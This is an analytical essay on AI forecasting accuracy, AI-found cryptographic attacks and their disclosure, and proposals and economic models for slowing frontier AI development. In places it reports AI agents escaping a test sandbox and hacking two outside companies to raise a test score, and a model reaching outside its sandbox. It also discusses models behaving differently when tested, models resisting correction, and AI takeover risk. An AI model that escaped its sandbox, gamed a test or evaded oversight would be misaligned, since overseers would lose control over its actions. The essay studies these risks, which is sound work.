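In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the five-year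 error stands under the question's rules, but the score is an unreliable measure of programming ability.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

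The panellists' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, implies a doubling time of 7.1 months. That is almost exactly the rate METR had published in 2025 and had since revised, though the panellists may not have done this calculation. They also predicted the first eight-hour horizon for 2030, and superforecasters predicted it for 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, as METR's newest figure for the 50% horizon suggests, it reached eight hours around October 2026. Even at the old rate, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

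### Two Millennium problems and the fine print

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve one. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

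AI helped to solve two of them within about fifteen months. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) responded on 10 September to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians and AI models worked out together. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day.

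A straight line between the experts' 20% and 60% forecasts reaches 50% in mid-2038, almost twelve years after the first solution. Part of that gap is the time needed for recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which the question requires. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Recognition took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Subtracting two to seven years for this process leaves an error about AI of roughly five to ten years.

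The same rules could reverse the scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait. Clay has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The 2027 question will therefore probably resolve as "no", which would give Mayland a nearly perfect score of 0.0004 even though AI had helped to solve two problems by then. Because he would earn that score by reading the rules, it would not be evidence of foresight about AI. His 40% forecast for 2030, twice the panel's median, is a better indication of his foresight.

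Other forecasters did little better than the panel. In July 2025, the prediction market Manifold put the probability at 31% in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*. In June 2026, a few months before the Navier–Stokes result, the median forecast among seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. However, that question requires the AI to work on its own and also requires a peer-reviewed paper.

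Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer. He said in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited him, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss company statements. One of the latter quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A rival company solved one about two months after Hassabis's date. One accurate forecast doesn't make executives reliable, since they gain from optimism, but the panellists who discounted him entirely ignored useful information.

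### A lean towards slow progress

If forecasters are well calibrated, results should come in above their median forecast about half the time. All seven AI results with a clear outcome so far (four from the tournament, plus virology, programming and mathematics) came in ahead of the forecasts. If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, the chance of all seven coming in ahead would be 1 in 128.

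The true odds are less extreme, because the questions aren't independent (one surge in language models can raise several scores at once) and people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. But the pattern has lasted from 2022 to 2026, across different groups of experts and different subjects, and it continued after FRI published its finding that forecasters underestimate AI. The most plausible explanation is that forecasters consistently lean towards predicting slow progress.

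It doesn't extend to everything. These are the clearest cases where forecasters expected too much:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg (experts), $4.50 (superforecasters) | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes (experts), 0.32 (superforecasters) | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Novices who complete three laboratory tasks with AI help | 27% | 5% |
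| Novices who complete them with only the internet | 12% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, and FRI had asked people to predict the trial's outcome. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology. Too few novices succeeded in either group of the trial to show that AI made them worse, but the results rule out anything like the improvement forecasters had expected.

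All four cases involve physical work, equipment or industry, whereas the capability results came from tests that a model can take on a computer. Two climate technologies and one trial are only weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI on computer tasks and overestimate technology in the physical world, but the panel's forecasts about adoption will soon provide more. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. They provided 0.27% in late 2024, so the share would have to triple every year. Mayland expects it to double every year, reaching 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

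Until such results arrive, an institution can still allow for experts' tendency to predict dates that are too late. If it plans to be ready by the median date, it will be late half the time even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Planning for the date by which experts see a 25% chance of arrival is safer. For artificial general intelligence, which the panel defines as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, that date is 2039 and the median is 2050. Both dates are conditional on its arrival this century, and given the record so far, even 2039 may be too late.

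### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The tournament's original purpose was to learn whose warnings about catastrophe deserve belief. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and minimal convergence, despite months of argument.

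The experts gave rapid AI progress higher probabilities, which proved more accurate, and they also worried more about extinction. But their accuracy about AI progress does little to support that worry. When FRI compared individuals, the correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about each long-term risk was close to zero and never statistically significant.

In the panel, general forecasting skill was also a poor guide to AI progress. Murphy and colleagues compared the public's answers with their accuracy in earlier studies and found only weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.27. On the Millennium question, people who had been less accurate in those studies tended to expect faster progress, which turned out to be the better guess.

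A forecast of capability covers only the first step towards a forecast of harm. For an epidemic, somebody also has to want to cause one, carry out the model's advice in a laboratory, and get past any safeguards and public health measures. FRI's biology studies found that forecasters erred in opposite directions on two of these steps. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. Someone who corrected only the first error would have been too alarmed about novices. After seeing the results of the laboratory trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. But the trial tested novices with older models, so it doesn't settle what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

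Economists disagree in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive.

### Risks that happen once or never

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI remains an assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at almost everything.

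| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So experts think the pace of capability matters a great deal. But only one scenario can come true, and nobody will observe what would have happened in the other, so the fivefold difference by 2100 can never be checked. Neither can the panel's estimate that rapid progress would raise the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 by about half.

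The Brier score doesn't help in judging forecasts of human extinction, because they can be scored only if humanity survives, and survival always favours the lower forecast. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will score 0.00001, so the lower forecast will win by a trivial margin.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score, but scoring them is slow. The biology survey's two estimates of the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5%. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and the technology would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

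For questions whose answers can't be checked, FRI has considered rewarding people for how their forecasts compare with those of others. Some methods of this kind can encourage honest answers, but they can't reveal an error that everybody shares. A panel that collectively leaned towards predicting slow progress would have looked fine by that standard.

It is better to ask about lesser harms that would come first. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. If it happens, both groups think there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035. A question's wording can still decide how it resolves. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days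 after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

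## Discoveries shared with defenders before release

Institutions that failed to foresee a capability can still prepare for it if whoever has it first warns them before releasing it. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, telling the maker privately and publishing once a fix exists. Anthropic did something similar twice in 2026, with a hacking model in April and a mathematical attack on encryption in November.

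Under the lead-time formula, both cases start with a negative lead, because a model already had the capability before anyone outside the company could prepare. Advance disclosure creates a head start over other people who might use the same capability:

head start = date others can use it − date defenders learn of it

### A new attack on lattice cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Lattice cryptography is a leading replacement. It hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The two main lattice standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use to sign messages and software. Both rely on structured lattices, whose regular algebraic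 pattern makes them efficient but may also help an attacker.

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time. (CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts.) If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks, k, stays fixed, the time grows roughly as

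n^(c · log n)

where c is a constant. This is called quasi-polynomial growth, and it is much slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers had counted on. Suppose the best older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes n^(16 · log₂ n).

| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |

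In this invented example, the new attack becomes the better one only when n reaches nearly 5,000. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256. Their stronger versions add blocks instead of enlarging them, and extra blocks make the new attack much slower. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

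The panel still expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advises users to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

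### Fourteen days of warning

Anthropic gave the results to several of the panel's members on November 16, 14 days before publication. That was enough time for the panel to release its assessment on the same day as the papers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the US government before publishing, but gives no date for that briefing. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The announcement came 17 days after the panel members received the results and three days after the attack was published.

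The disclosure went well partly because the discovery turned out to be harmless in practice. Two weeks were enough to assess the danger, but they would not have been enough to replace ML-KEM if the attack had broken it. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that the non-lattice backup for key exchange is still unfinished. Replacing encryption also takes years. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else.

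### Mythos Preview and its forty early users

Claude Mythos Preview was a more immediate danger. It can find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, and it was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing when it unveiled the model on April 7. Brave New Coin's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Is a Bigger Threat to DeFi Than Quantum Computing* describes the project as a defensive coalition of roughly 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The makers of widely used software could then search their own products for flaws before criminals had a similar model.

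The length of their head start depends on which later model counts as similar.

| Event | Date | Time since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview's first score on AISI's range | By May | About a month |
| Anthropic has released the successors Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | By June 12 | At most 66 days |
| An open model catches up, if the lag is AISI's 4 to 7 months | August to November | 4 to 7 months |

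The last row matters most for crime, because criminals can strip the safeguards from an open model. It is also the least certain, since it applies AISI's estimate for two other open models to Mythos Preview.

In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, describes technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month in the autumn. These figures cover the whole industry, so they cannot show how many flaws Glasswing's members found with Mythos Preview. They also don't include the number of flaws that remain, and a thousand fixes would be much more reassuring if the kernel had 1,200 serious flaws than if it had 20,000.

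At the start of November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two reports are compatible because the attackers were using weaknesses that defenders already knew about. They used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones, and the NCSC did not think these tools gave them any new ability. The timing fits the last row of the table, but the attacks are not yet evidence that criminals have a model as good as Mythos Preview.

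A head start is long enough only if it covers the time to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. If finding and fixing the flaw take a month each and installation takes four, defenders need six months. Early access to a model shortens the first two steps, but a hospital that updates its computers twice a year gains very little. The head start was probably long enough for large software makers to fix many flaws, but too short for many of the organisations that use their products to install the fixes.

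### Why two weeks were enough for cryptographers

Cryptographers agree to measure a scheme's strength by the number of operations the best known attack needs, and NIST sets levels that a scheme has to reach. The lowest level is the difficulty of finding a 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, by trying every possibility. NIST puts this at about 2¹⁴³ operations on an ordinary computer.

HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, shows how useful such a level is. In July, Anthropic published an attack that a researcher had developed with Mythos Preview. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model worked on it for about 60 hours and that the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far too many for any attacker, but well below NIST's lowest level. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum.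 Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June, so they had already had time to assess it. Because everyone had accepted the level in advance, they could reject a scheme that nobody could break in practice.

Computer-checked proofs saved time in the lattice case. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs were checked in Lean. The panel could therefore spend its two weeks on what the theorems meant for real systems instead of looking for mistakes in the proofs. It still had to estimate separately the computing resources the attack would need at n = 256, and it used AI models to help.

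The panel was new, but experts had been attacking HAWK since 2022, and it had survived two rounds of review. Doubts about structured lattices were also familiar. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) published an argument that no expert would still rely on ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, as the foundation of security. The timing also helped. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones.

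### What is missing for loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Researchers have no equivalent of NIST's levels for it. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, and no agreed standard determines whether that rate is acceptable. Nobody knows how to convert such a rate into a chance of disaster, so even a lower rate would not show whether the risk is acceptable.

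Researchers also lack proof that a model will stay under human control. Mathematicians can prove things about a lattice problem because it has an exact definition, but nobody has written an exact definition of "stays under human control" that covers everything a model might meet in real use. Researchers therefore have to rely on samples of behaviour. Testing a lattice problem doesn't change how hard it is, but a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

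METR, Apollo Research, AISI and other groups have experts who evaluate AI models, although this community is younger than the one in computer security and depends on companies for access. Giving these groups a new model two weeks early would be worthwhile, but they could not repair what they found. Software makers who learn of a flaw can patch their own programs, and website operators can change their encryption. If evaluators discover that a model resists correction, however, the developer has to fix it or keep it unreleased.

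The CIRG panel recommends that AI companies report which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. A developer could immediately do the same for loss of control by publishing how many hours its staff spent trying to make a model evade oversight, which methods they used and which ones failed. This would let readers distinguish a careful search that found nothing from a brief one, though it would not provide a unit for measuring safety.

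### Discoveries that outsiders cannot assess

Defenders got these head starts only because the discoverers chose to share what they had found. Anthropic chose when to brief the panel and could have told nobody. A criminal group or a hostile government that made the same discovery first would probably have kept it secret. Events in the week after the lattice papers appeared show how little outsiders learn when a discoverer discloses less.

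On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, but would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through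 classified channels.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

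Outsiders can't calculate the head start without the dates, but anonymous sources provide a rough bound. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October, and that the companies paused such work at the NSA's request. If the discovery prompted the pause, the government knew one to two months, perhaps longer, before it warned the public.

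The same report mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses between late December and late January, counting from October. Models that American companies have not released may be further ahead, which would allow more time. But Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but a head start cannot protect any of the rest that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

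Outsiders also do not know what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects their guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main types of current web encryption are affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack a widely used type called 256-bit elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. NIST's statement does not help to choose between these views, because NIST appears to have assessed only the published lattice work. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

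There is good reason for secrecy here, because publishing the method could give attackers a working tool before defenders have protected their systems. But secrecy also requires the public to trust the NSA, whose job includes breaking codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did and kept them for its own use, defenders started years later than they could have. The agency is now considering a rule that would let it see significant AI findings in code-breaking before anyone else. The rule would make disclosure to the government more reliable, but a panel like CIRG might have to wait for the NSA's permission before it learned anything.

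Part of this secrecy is unnecessary. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its paper on the day it makes a discovery, without revealing anything about the attack. Once the paper was safe to release, anyone could check it against the fingerprint and work out how much warning defenders had received.

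## Rules that would slow development when safety lags

Slower development would give defenders time before any model acquires a dangerous capability, whereas advance disclosure gives them some time only afterward. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make slower development possible, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later.

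thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, reprints the text. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. They want the US government to back joint work between countries on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it.

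A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to raise their score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said companies might have to pace development so that society had time to adapt. Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the 2012 proposal, found the statement too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly dangerous or almost certain to collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

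### Four ways to slow a company down

The signatories did not specify how a slowdown would work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested four options about a week later. Its staff had spent less than a week on them, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents them as tentative:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers
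- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research
- a minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research, such as nine months since the end of training
- a cap on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

The group would start with the pause, because it takes almost no preparation, then add either minimum shares or a minimum age, and work towards the risk cap. It is confident that companies should slow down sharply once they reach the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply before that point. Their median estimates of when companies will reach it range from 2027 to 2030.

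A minimum age would restrain companies most when progress is fastest. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the newest model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is 5.7. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt AI will greatly accelerate its own development could accept this rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. Companies would also tend to release a model to the public before using it for their own research, so outsiders would have months to learn what it can do.

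Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its CEO, Amodei, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in legislation, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). At the faster doubling rate, the time horizon grows by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days.

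Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if there are six more generations of Claude, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. One advantage of the wait is that it applies only to capability research, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before their colleagues use it to build the next one.

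The AI Futures Project's figure of 1% a month is based on several guesses. Its staff suppose that, at full speed, going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think a risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40%. Spread evenly over 18 months and three companies, 40% comes to roughly 0.9% a month per company. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, the average would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

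The group admits that 1% is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The group defends the higher figure by arguing that keeping the risk to even 1% may be extremely difficult during such rapid change.

### Why the safety research would be public

An inspector could probably tell whether a company's chips are serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, because the company knows more about the work than the inspector does and most research contributes to both.

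The AI Futures Project therefore wants inspectors to check whether the work is public rather than whether it is about safety. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage if it kept the result secret. If it has to publish the code and the result, its competitors get the same improvement for free, and most of the advantage disappears. The company then has little reason to use its safety allowance for capability research.

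Publication can also weaken safety research. Useful experiments often involve a company's latest models and production code. The company won't want to reveal these, so it may run the experiments on older or simpler systems and learn less. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Companies could keep some details secret with an auditor's approval, and the government could raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked.

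Publishing this research will give every competitor, including foreign ones, any capability advance that comes out of it. Anthropic gave the same reason for redacting METR's assessment. Publication doesn't guarantee good research either, and an inspector who checked only for publication would have to approve expensive experiments from which nobody learned anything.

### What a slowdown would cost

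IFP supports preparing for a slowdown but worries about the benefits people would lose, such as faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. It proposes a conditional slowdown, in which the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI or making further automation safer.

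Under this version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to prevent daily jumps in capability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos. It also fears that an unprepared government would overreact to a disaster. A ban on data centres, which some politicians have proposed, would slow AI research but also deprive hospitals and laboratories of AI they could use safely.

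IFP's version could attract people who disagree about whether automated research will cause dangerous acceleration, because those who believe it never will can agree to a threshold that they expect no company to cross. But someone has to notice in time if a company does cross it, and Anthropic may have been almost four months late in recognising that it had met its own threshold.

### A model of safety research and catastrophe

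The value of a slowdown depends on what people learn during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much they would have to learn. Gan considers a regulator that makes two promises. The first is to cap the hazard, which is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. The second is to delay no capability by more than a year, so that a rival country cannot overtake. Keeping both promises depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers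 the hazard.

In the model, a company divides its computing power K between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed these get 45%, 50% and 5%, and K doubles every six months. Capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top experts. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where x is the share for capability research and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F makes that research. Four times as much computing power doubles the speed of progress. Since φ rises tenfold along the way, progress also feeds on itself, and the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three of its 18 months.

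Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

dS/dt = a · 0.086 · y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

where s is the share for safety research and a is safety productivity, set to 1 for the value Gan assumes. At the usual share of 5%, y is 1. Devoting all computing power to safety multiplies the share by 20 but raises y only to 2.74, because extra chips bring diminishing returns and some learning needs no dedicated chips at all.

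The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, Gan's term for the danger per month of operating a model of capability F, and k is the step hazard, the danger of each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both in the same proportion, and every additional 0.69 of S halves them. If the monthly hazards add up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to H = 1.386.

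### Is there enough time?

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The final model's hazard is 2.82 / 0.0492, or about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far requires ln 57 ≈ 4.05 of safety knowledge, or 5.8 halvings.
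2. With all computing power on safety, knowledge grows by 0.086 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month, so one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The company therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.
4. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 that the deadline allows.
5. If research is less productive, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. They still fit into 30 months only if productivity is at least 17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57 of the assumed value.

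Below 0.57, no rule can guarantee both promised outcomes. The true requirement is probably higher, because these steps assume that the company spends all 30 months on safety research yet still builds the final model.

Reducing the ceiling to a tenth of its value would raise the minimum time only from 17.2 months to about 27, because each halving of the hazard takes equally long under the equation for S. In real research, the easiest problems may be solved first, so the sixth halving may take far longer than the first.

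### Learning first, then catching up

Gan also describes a policy called learn-then-replay that comes close to this limit. For a year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops capability exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so this development takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% can stay on safety research.

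Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Of the policies in this literature, learn-then-replay follows Muehlhauser and Salamon's proposal most closely, because the company builds up safety knowledge before it does any more work on capability.

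Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, since service would then return to the level it would have reached at full speed. The company's survival is a more serious problem. The model assumes that the company's computing power quadruples every year regardless, but a company with no paying customers for two and a half years might not be able to buy the chips.

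If better evidence let a regulator rule out safety productivity below the assumed value, it could choose a rule under which customers lose much less. The company would study safety for 7.5 months and then devote 21% of its computing power to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

All of this depends on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge became obsolete, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Knowledge could easily become obsolete if, for example, researchers spent a year learning to read a model's written reasoning and the model's successors stopped reasoning in words.

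Gan and the AI Futures Project also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers to have extra time late, when the danger is greatest and smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a year-long pause works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The current model is still fairly harmless then, and nearly all the danger that new knowledge could prevent lies ahead. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If research is three times as productive by the end and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in.

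### When a ceiling makes things worse

Slowing development also gives existing models more time to cause a catastrophe. Suppose operating a company's models adds 0.02 to the total hazard each month, and developing the next generation adds 0.10 however long it takes. If development takes five months, the total is 0.20, or an 18% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months and the company learns nothing about safety, the total is 0.50, or a 39% chance. The extra months are worthwhile only if safety research lowers the hazard enough to offset the longer exposure.

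A ceiling on monthly risk is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't limit the number of months. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario adds up to 1.386. A company that complies by staying exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 reaches the same total after 28 months. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, enforcing the ceiling delays development by 52 months, and 52 months at the ceiling carry a 92% chance of catastrophe.

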